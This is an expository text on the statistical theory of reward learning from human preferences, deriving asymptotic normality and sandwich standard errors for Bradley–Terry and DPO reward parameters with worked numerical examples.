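# Asymptotic normality of reward parameters learned from human preferences

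## Reward learning as an estimation problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a developer fits a numerical score (the reward) to their choices, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. Fitting the reward is an ordinary estimation problem. It turns a finite, noisy sample of choices into a vector of parameters, and another sample, from other annotators or just from another week, would have produced a somewhat different vector. Asymptotic normality means that in large samples these differences follow a normal distribution whose spread can be estimated from the data. Where it holds, a developer can put an error bar on a reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, want such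 error bars to help decide which comparisons to collect next, compare models, and make the later training more cautious where the reward is poorly known.

### How a comparison comes about

A developer takes a prompt x, samples two responses y₁ and y₂ from one or more language models, and asks an annotator which is better. The resulting comparison consists of the prompt, the two responses, and a label z that is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged responses from 21 language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was the second response,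 so z = 0.

Annotators often supply more than a binary choice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes interfaces with five- or eight-point scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and notes that developers usually collapse the answer to a binary label before training. It also points out that the label records only which response was better, so both may be wrong.

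The comparison design determines which response pairs the annotators see. In the notation of *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), it consists of a distribution ρ over prompts and a joint distribution μ(· | x) over pairs of responses to a prompt x. The developer creates the population of response pairs by choosing the prompts and the models, whereas an opinion pollster samples from voters who exist independently of the poll. Every average over "the population" below is therefore an average under the design the developer chose.

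### The Bradley–Terry model and the logistic loss

To get from choices to a score one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all reward learning uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each response has a latent reward r(x, y), and the first response wins with probability

P(z = 1 | x, y₁, y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

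where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a fair coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, which fixes the units in which rewards come. Only the gap enters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and a single function r serves for all annotators, whoever they are. Both features cause trouble later on.

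Now let the reward depend on a parameter vector θ, and write Δ_θ = r_θ(x, y₁) − r_θ(x, y₂). The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label that the annotator actually chose:

ℓ(θ) = −z log σ(Δ_θ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ_θ).

Papers on language models usually write this loss in the equivalent form −log σ(r_θ(x, chosen) − r_θ(x, rejected)). The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response's fitted reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, 0.69 if the two are equal, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Minimising the average loss over the data is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable.

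The simplest case is a linear reward, r_θ(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of numerical features of the prompt and response. Then Δ_θ = θᵀg with g = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), so P(z = 1) = σ(θᵀg). This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical variables, with the feature differences as the variables and no intercept. The existing theory of logistic regression therefore applies to linear rewards almost unchanged.

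### What the parameters are in practice

In a language model, the features come from the network itself. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns a text into a sequence of vectors called hidden states, and its last layer converts these into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, a developer replaces that layer with a scalar head, a linear map from a hidden state, usually the final token's, to a single number. If training adjusts only the head, φ(x, y) is the hidden state, θ is the head's weight vector, and the fit is the logistic regression above. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this case. Even this regression is large. Liu and colleagues report that the feature vector has 768 entries for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288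 for GPT-3.

In practice, developers usually train the whole network along with the head. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was trained this way, and that they hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis. When everything is trainable, θ contains all the weights, often billions of them. The gradient difference, which is the gradient of the first response's reward with respect to θ minus that of the second, takes the place of g. For a linear reward this is still the difference of features, but for a neural one it changes as θ changes, and the average loss is no longer a bowl with a single minimum. According to Lambert, developers also commonly make only one pass over the preference data to avoid overfitting, so the final weights are not guaranteed to minimise the average loss.

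Direct preference optimisation (DPO) appears to avoid reward learning, since it trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It fits a reward all the same. A policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is a rule giving the probability π(y | x) of each response to a prompt; a language model is one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual goal of the later training stage: maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref. For a given reward r the best policy has a known form,

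π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on that difference. DPO is therefore the same kind of estimation problem. It minimises the logistic loss above with r_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where θ is now the parameter vector of the policy. The gradient difference becomes β[∇_θ log π_θ(y₁ | x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y₂ | x)].

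### The statistical vocabulary, on a small example

Suppose the reward depends only on whether a response cites a source (φ = 1) or not (φ = 0). A developer collects n = 100 comparisons, each with a citing response listed first and a non-citing one second, so g = 1 every time and the first response wins with probability σ(θ). The citing response wins 70 times.

The empirical risk L_n(θ) is the average loss over the observed comparisons, here −0.7 log σ(θ) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(θ)). The population risk L(θ) is the expected loss on a fresh comparison from the same design. Its formula replaces 0.7 with p, the unknown probability that the citing response wins, and 0.3 with 1 − p. The target θ* minimises L, and the estimate θ̂ exactly or nearly minimises L_n. In the example, σ(θ*) = p and σ(θ̂) = 0.7, so θ̂ = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Statisticians call an estimator that optimises a sample average an M-estimator,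 and one that solves an equation of the form "sample average = 0" a Z-estimator. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so θ̂ is usually both.

The gradient of the risk is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. In the example there is one parameter, so the gradient is the single number σ(θ) − 0.7. At θ = 0 it equals −0.2, so raising θ lowers the risk, and at θ̂ it is zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives and measures curvature. In the example it is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), or 0.21 at the estimate. Curvature determines how far the minimum moves when the data change. If the citing response had won 71 times, θ̂ would have risen by about 0.01/0.21, or 0.05. With less curvature, the same extra win would have moved it further.

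If p is 0.7, the share of wins typically misses it by 0.046 in 100 comparisons and by 0.0046 in 10,000, so the error shrinks like 1/√n. Multiplied by √n, the error has a standard deviation of 0.46 for every n, and its distribution approaches a normal one as n grows. A sequence of random quantities converges in distribution to a normal one if, for every cut-off, the probability of falling below the cut-off approaches the normal probability. Statements of the form √n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, V) include the √n because the error would otherwise shrink to zero. Here V is the limiting variance, or a covariance matrix when there are several parameters.

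The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an estimator over repeated samples. For θ̂ it is 0.22, which is the typical error of 0.046 in the share of wins divided by the curvature of 0.21. A 95 per cent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 0.4 to 1.3, which corresponds to a winning probability between 60 and 78 per cent. Coverage is a property of the procedure, namely the share of repeated samples in which the interval it produces contains the target. The real coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval may be well below 95 per cent if the standard error is too small, for example because the 100 labels came from ten people who each judged ten nearly identical pairs. Nothing in the output will show this problem.

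### Parameters, rewards and policies

The 0.85 in the example measures how much these annotators value a citation. In older uses of the Bradley–Terry model, such as ranking a fixed set of competitors, every parameter has a similar meaning, as the score of a player or product. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) surveys results from that tradition in which a normal limit, together with a consistent estimate of its variance, yields confidence intervals for a small number of these scores. A single weight deep inside a transformer has no such meaning, and hardly anyone would want a confidence interval for it.

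People often want to know the reward r_θ(x, y) of a particular response, or the difference in reward between two responses. Both are functions of the parameters, and they can be estimated precisely even when the individual parameters cannot, because many different settings of the weights give nearly the same rewards. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the reward of a single response, based on a normal limit and a variance estimated from the data.

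A further quantity of interest is the value of a policy, the average reward that its responses would earn. Feng and colleagues write it as J(π), the expected true reward minus the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Achieving a high value is arguably the purpose of reward learning, but good parameter estimates do not guarantee it. Zhu and colleagues prove that with a linear reward and a correct Bradley–Terry model, the estimation error shrinks at the rate √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters. They also show that for any sample size there are problems in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. The two results are compatible because the error in the first is weighted by how much information the comparisons provide about each direction of θ. A response that annotators rarely saw contributes almost nothing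 to this error, but if noise gives it the highest fitted reward, the policy will pick it every time.

All three kinds of uncertainty are derived from the distribution of θ̂. For the standard Bradley–Terry setting, Liu and colleagues state the textbook result, √n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, I(θ*)⁻¹), where I is the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the loss under a correct model. This result relies on several assumptions about the data, the model and the number of parameters, and preference data can violate each of them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews a large literature establishing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators choose in some other way, there may be no true parameters for θ* to represent, although software will still return a θ̂ and a standard error. We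 therefore need to know when √n(θ̂ − θ*) is approximately normal and what value the estimates scatter around.

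## The classical theorem on M-estimators and its premises

The normal limit does not depend on the kind of data, so we set prompts and annotators aside for now. Let w₁, …, w_n be independent draws from one distribution, and let ℓ(w; θ) be the loss of the parameter vector θ on a data point w. The risks L_n and L, the target θ* and the estimate θ̂ keep their earlier meanings. The same theorem applies when θ̂ is the sample mean, which minimizes squared loss, ½(w − θ)², the sample median, which minimizes absolute loss, |w − θ|, or the maximum likelihood estimate, which minimizes the negative log-likelihood of a model.

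Stefanski and Boos (2001) use "M-estimator" for what other statisticians call a Z-estimator. Wang (2021), in *Z-estimators*, requires only that a Z-estimator solve its equation approximately. The distinction between minimising a risk and finding a zero of its gradient matters when the gradient is also zero at points other than the minimum.

### The theorem

The premises are these:

1. The population risk has a unique minimiser θ*, and θ* lies in the interior of the set of allowed parameters.
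2. The estimate is consistent, meaning that the probability of θ̂ lying further than any fixed distance from θ* goes to zero as n grows.
3. The empirical gradient at the target obeys a central limit theorem, √n ∇L_n(θ*) → N(0, B).
4. The Hessian A = ∇²L(θ*) is invertible.
5. The optimiser comes close enough to the minimum that the gradient ∇L_n(θ̂) is of smaller order than n^(−1/2).
6. The number of parameters stays fixed as n grows.

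If the loss is also smooth enough, then

√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, A⁻¹BA⁻¹).

For independent data, B is E[∇ℓ(w; θ*) ∇ℓ(w; θ*)ᵀ], the covariance of a single observation's gradient. Newey and McFadden give the usual textbook condition for "smooth enough" in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of the 1994 *Handbook of Econometrics*. The loss must have two continuous derivatives near θ*, and the sample Hessian ∇²L_n must converge to a continuous limit uniformly over a neighbourhood of θ*. Weaker conditions are enough, as the sample median example shows later.

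With a single parameter, the limiting variance is B/A². The estimate is noisy when the slope of the risk varies a lot from sample to sample (large B) or when the risk is flat around its minimum (small A). In the earlier citation example, A and B both equal 0.21 at a winning probability of 0.7, so the limiting variance is 1/0.21 ≈ 4.76, which agrees with the standard error found there.

### The derivation

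The proof starts from the gradient at the estimate and expands it around the target. Applying the mean value theorem to each component of the gradient gives

∇L_n(θ̂) = ∇L_n(θ*) + H̄(θ̂ − θ*),

where H̄ contains second derivatives of L_n at points between θ̂ and θ*. (Each row may need its own point.) The left-hand side is nearly zero because the optimiser has done its work. Multiplying by √n and solving for the error gives

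√n(θ̂ − θ*) = −H̄⁻¹ √n ∇L_n(θ*) + a remainder that vanishes.

The gradient ∇L_n(θ*) is the average of the gradients of n independent observations. Each has expectation zero, because the gradient of L is zero at an interior minimum. By the central limit theorem, √n ∇L_n(θ*) converges in distribution to N(0, B).

The matrix H̄ converges to A. The estimator is consistent, so the intermediate points converge to θ*, and the average of the second derivatives converges to its expectation by a law of large numbers. This law must hold uniformly in θ, because the intermediate points are random and depend on the same data. Since A is invertible and matrix inversion is continuous there, H̄⁻¹ converges to A⁻¹.

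Slutsky's theorem lets us multiply the limits when one factor converges in distribution and the other converges to a constant. The limit here is −A⁻¹ times a normal vector with covariance B, which is a normal vector with covariance A⁻¹BA⁻¹.

Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, calls the maximum likelihood version of this result "arguably the most important equation in theoretical statistics". It gives the approximate distribution of the estimate even when there is no formula for the estimate, only a computer program that finds it. Geyer warns that the theorem applies when n is sufficiently large but gives no way to tell whether a particular n is large enough. He advises anyone worried about this to simulate.

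### What goes wrong without each premise

Suppose first that the target lies on the edge of the allowed set (premise 1). Newey and McFadden consider estimating the mean of a normal distribution, restricted to be non-negative, when the true mean is exactly zero. The estimate is 0 when the sample average is negative, which happens half the time, and equals the sample average otherwise. The distribution of √n θ̂ is therefore a spike at zero plus the right half of a bell curve, however large the sample. The problem is worse when the minimiser is not unique. If the risk depends on two parameters only through their sum, every point on a line minimises it, and where on the line θ̂ ends up may depend on the optimiser's starting point.

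The theorem requires consistency (premise 2) because the expansion only applies close to θ*. An optimiser can get stuck elsewhere if the risk has several local minima. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist. Newey and McFadden point out that its likelihood has one global maximum, yet the derivative with respect to the centre can be zero at many points, even in large samples. They suggest running the optimiser from several starting values and keeping the best result. Geyer starts it at the sample median, which is a good estimate of the centre, so the nearest local maximum is the right one.

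A convex loss removes this difficulty because every local minimum is global. For a convex negative log-likelihood, Newey and McFadden prove consistency assuming little more than a unique target and a finite expected loss at each θ. Without convexity, proofs usually require L_n to converge to L uniformly over the whole parameter set and the minimum to be well separated, meaning that no θ far from the minimizer has a risk arbitrarily close to the lowest.

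The central limit theorem for the gradient (premise 3) can fail if the gradient has no finite variance. Under squared loss, for example, the estimate is the sample average, and the average of a million independent standard Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw. Strong dependence between observations can also destroy the normal limit, as in Newey and McFadden's example of regressing a random walk on its own previous value. Milder dependence usually preserves the normal limit but adds covariances between the gradients of different observations to B.

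An invertible Hessian (premise 4) means that the risk curves upwards in every direction from θ*. A unique minimum does not guarantee this. For example, suppose we fit data w with mean zero and variance 1 using the loss ½(w − θ³)². The estimate is the cube root of the sample average, which is consistent for θ* = 0. But the population risk is ½(1 + θ⁶), whose second derivative at zero is zero. The error shrinks like n^(−1/6) instead of n^(−1/2), so a million observations still leave an error of about 0.1, and the limiting distribution is that of the cube root of a normal variable.

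If the optimiser stops too early (premise 5), a gradient δ remains and shifts the estimate by about A⁻¹δ. Suppose A = B = 1 and n = 10,000, so the standard error is 0.01. A remaining gradient of 0.01, always in the same direction, shifts the estimate by one standard error, and a nominal 95 per cent interval then covers the target only 83 per cent of the time. A gradient of that size can easily remain when the loss curve looks flat.

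Exact optimisation is unnecessary, however. Newey and McFadden prove that a single Newton step,

θ_new = θ_start − H⁻¹ ∇L_n(θ_start),

has the same normal limit as the exact minimiser. Here H is the sample Hessian at θ_start or any other consistent estimate of A. The result requires the starting estimate to have an error of order n^(−1/2) already, so it does not help an optimiser that is still far from the target. For maximum likelihood they cite a further result by Rothenberg, from 1984, that a second step brings the estimate so close to the exact one that the difference is of smaller order than 1/n.

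Premise 6, that the number of parameters is fixed, is easy to overlook because the algebra looks the same without it. The proof applies the central limit theorem to a vector of fixed length and the law of large numbers to a matrix of fixed size, and it drops remainders that may accumulate as the dimension grows. In the extreme case of linear regression with as many parameters as observations, the fitted line or plane generally passes through every data point. Every observation's gradient is then zero at θ̂, so the estimate of B computed from these gradients is zero however noisy the data are.

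In a well-behaved model, the list can shrink to a single requirement. Newey and McFadden show this for probit regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes that uses the normal distribution function in place of the logistic one used in logistic regression. If the data are independent and the model is correct, the normal limit follows as long as the matrix E[xxᵀ] exists and is invertible, where x is the vector of explanatory variables. The loss is already smooth and convex, and the parameter space has no boundary, so these properties need no separate assumptions.

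### Losses that are not smooth

The Taylor proof fails for the sample median. The derivative of |w − θ| with respect to θ is −1 if the observation w lies above θ and +1 if it lies below. The second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the sample Hessian is zero, and the proof requires dividing by it. Yet statisticians have long known that the sample median is approximately normal.

The result still holds because taking expectations smooths out the corners. If F(θ) is the probability that an observation falls below θ, the population risk has slope 2F(θ) − 1. Its second derivative at the median θ* is 2f(θ*), where f is the density of the data. This can serve as A as long as the density at the median is positive. We therefore need a proof that differentiates only the population risk.

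Empirical process theory provides one. It studies the gap between sample averages and their expectations at many parameter values simultaneously. Write this gap, for the gradient, as

G_n(θ) = √n[∇L_n(θ) − ∇L(θ)].

The key condition is stochastic equicontinuity, which requires the noise to be nearly the same at nearby parameter values. More exactly, G_n(θ̂) − G_n(θ*) must go to zero in probability when θ̂ converges to θ*. Since √n ∇L_n(θ̂) is negligible and ∇L(θ*) is zero,

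√n ∇L(θ̂) = −G_n(θ̂) + negligible terms = −G_n(θ*) + negligible terms = −√n ∇L_n(θ*) + negligible terms.

The left-hand side contains only the population gradient, which is approximately A√n(θ̂ − θ*). Solving for the error gives the same limit as before.

This argument is the core of the Z-estimator master theorem. The theorem assumes a consistent estimate, a nearly zero gradient at θ̂, a limit for √n ∇L_n(θ*), stochastic equicontinuity, and a population gradient with an invertible derivative at θ*. It does not require the loss itself to have a second derivative. It can also cover parameters that are functions, which Wang's definition of a Z-estimator allows by using general normed spaces. The theorem then needs a stronger central limit theorem in place of a fixed dimension.

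Equicontinuity is easy to verify for the median. The difference in G_n between θ* and a nearby θ comes only from observations that fall between them. If these make up a share p of the population, the difference has standard deviation 2√(p(1 − p)), which goes to zero as θ approaches θ*. At the median the gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so B = 1 and the limiting variance is 1/(4f(θ*)²). For normal data with variance σ², this is 1.57σ², compared with σ² for the sample mean, so the median needs about 57 per cent more observations to be equally precise.

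For maximum likelihood, the corresponding condition on the model is differentiability in quadratic mean. It requires the square root of the density to be approximately linear in θ, with an error that is small on average over w. Because the error is averaged, a density can have a corner at a single point and still satisfy the condition. One example is the Laplace density, ½e^(−|w − θ|), which has a sharp peak at θ and whose maximum likelihood estimate is the sample median.

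Asymptotic normality can fail when the density has a jump. If the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the maximum likelihood estimate is the largest observation. Its error shrinks like 1/n, and the rescaled error has an exponential limiting distribution. Le Cam (1990), in *Maximum Likelihood*, warned against the method's reputation for being best under all circumstances, given the many simple examples in which it performs poorly.

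### The information equality

Maximum likelihood has the loss ℓ(w; θ) = −log p_θ(w), where p_θ is the probability density under the model. Under a correct model the sandwich variance then simplifies. The proof starts from the fact that probabilities add up to one for every θ:

∫ p_θ(w) dw = 1.

Differentiate with respect to θ under the integral sign, and use ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇log p_θ. The result is

∫ p_θ ∇log p_θ dw = 0.

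A second round of differentiation gives

∫ p_θ ∇²log p_θ dw + ∫ p_θ (∇log p_θ)(∇log p_θ)ᵀ dw = 0.

Newey and McFadden justify the exchange of derivative and integral by requiring an integrable bound on the derivatives near θ.

Both integrals are expectations under p_θ, whatever distribution the real observations come from. If the real observations come from p_θ*, then at θ = θ* the first integral is −A and the second is B. So A = B, and the sandwich reduces to A⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information.

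If the observations come from some other density q, the identity still holds for p_θ*, but A and B are now averages under q, and in general they differ. The theorem still holds, because its proof requires the gradient at θ* to have expectation zero, which follows from θ* minimising L, whatever q is. As Geyer explains, θ* then represents the best approximation available within the model.

In regression, the same argument works conditionally on the explanatory variables, so only the model for the outcome given these variables must be correct. The equality also depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss leaves the estimate unchanged but doubles A and quadruples B. The sandwich variance stays the same, but A⁻¹ halves.

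The median shows how a wrong model can distort the estimated variance. Suppose someone fits the Laplace model above to data that are standard normal. The density at the median is 0.40, so A = 0.80 while B = 1. The sandwich formula gives the correct limiting variance of 1.57, but A⁻¹ gives 1.25 and B⁻¹ gives 1. A nominal 95 per cent interval would cover the true median about 92 per cent of the time with A⁻¹ and about 88 per cent with B⁻¹. If the data had followed the Laplace density, A and B would both be 1 and all three formulas would agree.

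Comparing A with B also tests the model. White (1982) proposed this test, called the information matrix test, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. *Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators* (2021) describes it as a comparison of some or all elements of the expected Hessian with the variance of the gradient, and classes it among the tests that need no explicit alternative model. A clear discrepancy is evidence that the model is wrong somewhere. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right, since a wrong model can also satisfy A = B.

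### Estimating the variance

Neither A nor B is known, since both depend on θ* and on the distribution of the data. The usual solution is to replace θ* with θ̂ and expectations with sample averages:

Â = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇²ℓ(wᵢ; θ̂),

B̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ; θ̂) ∇ℓ(wᵢ; θ̂)ᵀ.

The estimated covariance matrix of θ̂ is Â⁻¹B̂Â⁻¹/n, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors. It is called a "sandwich" because B̂ sits between two copies of Â⁻¹ (Geyer).

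The formula for B̂ is correct only for independent observations. If one person supplies many of the data points, it must also include the covariances between them. The formula for Â requires the loss to have second derivatives. For the sample median it would give zero, and the density at the median has to be estimated instead. Newey and McFadden mention numerical approximations for such cases.

With a correct model, Â⁻¹, B̂⁻¹ and the full sandwich all estimate the same matrix. Newey and McFadden note that large-sample theory gives no reason to prefer one, because all three lead to asymptotically correct intervals. The choice has to rest on convenience and small-sample behaviour, and they report that many results seem to favour estimators that avoid higher-order moments. If the model may be wrong, they recommend the full sandwich. It gives the right spread around θ*, but it does not correct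 for any difference between θ* and the parameter of interest.

### The influence of a single observation

The derivation also shows how much each data point contributes to the error. Replacing H̄ with A gives

θ̂ − θ* = (1/n) Σᵢ ψ(wᵢ) + a remainder of smaller order than n^(−1/2), with ψ(w) = −A⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w; θ*).

The function ψ is the influence function. To first order, an observation w shifts the estimate by ψ(w)/n. Statisticians call an estimator with such an expansion asymptotically linear. In large samples, the estimate behaves like the target plus an average of independent terms, however complicated the optimisation.

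For the sample mean, A = 1 and ψ(w) = w − θ*, so an observation's influence grows without limit with its distance from θ*. In a sample of 100, a value mistyped 1,000 units too high raises the mean by 10. For the median, ψ(w) is 1/(2f(θ*)) for every observation above θ* and −1/(2f(θ*)) for every observation below, so the mistyped value has no more influence than any other value above θ*. This is why Huber and others made influence functions a central tool of robust statistics, the study of estimators that tolerate a few bad data points.

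The influence function ψ(w) has covariance A⁻¹BA⁻¹, so it determines the limiting variance. It is often more convenient to work with than the variance formula. When observations are dependent within groups, one can sum the influences in each group before computing a covariance. To apply the delta method, one multiplies ψ by a derivative.

### Where the results come from

The theory began with maximum likelihood. R. A. Fisher outlined its large-sample behaviour in papers of 1921 and 1925. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, he offered several proofs that no asymptotically normal estimate can have a variance below the reciprocal of the information, and that maximum likelihood reaches this bound. Geyer presents the optimality claim as many theorems under various conditions. Abraham Wald proved consistency in 1949, and Newey and McFadden regard his proof as the prototype for estimators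 that optimise a criterion.

In 1964 Peter Huber generalised maximum likelihood by proposing to minimise a sum of functions chosen for their robustness. The M in "M-estimator" stands for "maximum likelihood-type". His 1967 paper gave weak conditions for consistency and asymptotic normality when the criterion is a sample average. Newey and McFadden credit that paper and White's 1982 paper with pointing out that the full sandwich variance is needed when the model is wrong.

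White showed that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even if the model is wrong, though not necessarily to the parameter of interest. He also showed that the standard tests (Wald, Lagrange multiplier and likelihood ratio) are invalid when the model is wrong, and supplied versions that remain valid.

By then econometricians had proved versions of the theorem for many nonlinear estimators, one at a time. Burguete, Gallant and Souza (1982), in *On Unification of the Asymptotic Theory of Nonlinear Econometric Models*, observed that each discussion roughly followed the classical treatment of maximum likelihood. Newey and McFadden organised this literature around a few general theorems in 1994. Statisticians more often cite *M–and Z-Estimators* (van der Vaart, 2012), which treats maximum likelihood as a special case. It is a chapter of his 1998 textbook *Asymptotic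 Statistics* that the publisher put online in 2012.

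## The gradient of the preference loss at the target

The classical theorem requires a central limit theorem for the empirical gradient at the target θ* (premise 3) and an invertible Hessian (premise 4). For the logistic preference loss, the Hessian and the covariance of the gradient have short formulas, which coincide when the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

### The gradient of one comparison

The loss on one comparison is −z log σ(Δ_θ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ_θ), where Δ_θ is the fitted reward gap between the first response and the second. Since log σ(u) has derivative 1 − σ(u), the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is

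−z(1 − σ(Δ_θ)) + (1 − z)σ(Δ_θ) = σ(Δ_θ) − z.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is

∇ℓ(θ) = (σ(Δ_θ) − z) g_θ, where g_θ = ∇r_θ(x, y₁) − ∇r_θ(x, y₂).

The factor σ(Δ_θ) − z is the prediction error, and the gradient difference g_θ is the direction in parameter space that widens the gap Δ_θ fastest. Suppose the fitted probability that the first response wins is 0.9. If it wins, the factor is −0.1 and a gradient descent step widens the gap slightly, but if it loses, the factor is 0.9 and a step nine times as large narrows the gap.

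Now let the Bradley–Terry model hold with parameter θ*, and write Δ* and g for the gap and the gradient difference at θ*. Once the prompt and the two responses are fixed, z equals 1 with probability σ(Δ*). The prediction error therefore averages zero, and its square averages σ(Δ*)(1 − σ(Δ*)), the variance of a biased coin flip. Averaging over prompts and pairs gives

E[∇ℓ(θ*)] = 0 and B = E[σ(Δ*)(1 − σ(Δ*)) g gᵀ].

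The central limit theorem requires only weak assumptions about the labels, because the prediction error always lies between −1 and 1. A heavy tail in the gradient can therefore only come from g.

For the Hessian we differentiate once more, using σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)):

∇²ℓ(θ) = σ′(Δ_θ) g_θ g_θᵀ + (σ(Δ_θ) − z) ∇²Δ_θ.

At θ* the second term has mean zero because it contains the prediction error. This leaves A = E[σ′(Δ*) g gᵀ], which equals B. This is the information equality, so the limiting variance of √n(θ̂ − θ*) is A⁻¹. With a linear reward, the second term is zero for every comparison, so the labels affect the sample Hessian only through θ̂, whereas with a neural reward the term is zero only on average, and only if the model is correct.

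The gradient at θ* averages zero for each pair separately, which is more than the theorem requires. If the model is correct, a developer can therefore show annotators any pairs without changing the target. The choice of pairs affects only A, and through A the precision of the estimate.

All the information about θ is in the label, because the developer chose the responses without reference to θ*. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, study the case where the paired items are drawn from a distribution with the unknown parameter. An M-estimator can then use both the items and the labels, and they show that adding the labels lowers its asymptotic variance.

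### The proof for a weighted loss

Feng and colleagues prove the normal limit for reward parameters in the paper that introduces PILAF, a method for choosing response pairs. Their result covers any distribution over pairs and a slightly more general loss, in which each comparison counts with a positive weight w(x) that depends on its prompt. It assumes that

- the reward is realisable, so that some θ* reproduces the annotators' true reward exactly and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model;
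- θ̂ is consistent, and √n times the empirical gradient at θ̂ goes to zero;
- the reward, its gradient and its Hessian are uniformly bounded and Lipschitz in θ, meaning that each changes at most in proportion to the change in θ;
- the matrix Σ = E[w(x) σ′(Δ*) g gᵀ] is nonsingular.

The last assumption appears only in the proof. The argument also requires independent comparisons, bounded weights and a target in the interior of the parameter set.

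The proof applies the Z-estimator master theorem to the gradient of the loss, and most of it is spent establishing stochastic equicontinuity. Because the Hessian of the loss is Lipschitz, a linear approximation to the gradient around θ* has an error of order ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². The slopes of the linear approximations to the sample and population gradients differ by the sample Hessian minus its expectation, which converges to zero by the law of large numbers.

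Two lemmas supply the matrices. Lemma B.5 differentiates the population gradient and finds that the Hessian at θ* is Σ, because the term with the second derivatives of the reward drops out as above. Lemma B.6 applies the central limit theorem to the weighted gradients, w(x)(σ(Δ*) − z)g. Their covariance contains the square of the weight:

B = E[w(x)² σ′(Δ*) g gᵀ].

The Hessian contains w and the covariance contains w², so the information equality fails even though the preference model is correct. Since w² is at most ‖w‖∞ w, where ‖w‖∞ is the largest weight, B is at most ‖w‖∞Σ. The limiting variance Ω = Σ⁻¹BΣ⁻¹ then satisfies

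Ω ⪯ ‖w‖∞ Σ⁻¹,

where ⪯ means that the variance of every linear combination of parameters is no larger on the left than on the right.

Suppose half the prompts have weight 0.5 and half have weight 1.5, and every comparison carries the same information I about a single parameter. Then A = I and B = 1.25I, so the true limiting variance is 1.25/I. Inverting the Hessian gives a variance of 1/I and a standard error about 11 per cent too small. The bound gives 1.5/I, so the standard error is about 10 per cent too large. The bound is useful for theory, but it isn't needed for a confidence interval, since we can estimate A and B from the data and use them in the sandwich formula.

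Consistency is the hardest of the listed conditions to satisfy for a neural reward, whose loss is not convex. Boundedness is also restrictive under DPO, because the reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) falls without bound as the policy's probability for a response approaches zero.

### Four hundred comparisons

Take a linear reward with one parameter and θ* = 1. A developer collects 400 independent comparisons, half with g = 1 and half with g = 3. The first response wins with probability σ(1) = 0.731 in one half and σ(3) = 0.953 in the other. The information from a comparison is g²σ′(θ*g), which is

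1 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 for g = 1, and
9 × 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.407 for g = 3.

The average is A = B ≈ 0.302. The standard error is 1/√(400 × 0.302), or about 0.091, so a typical 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.18.

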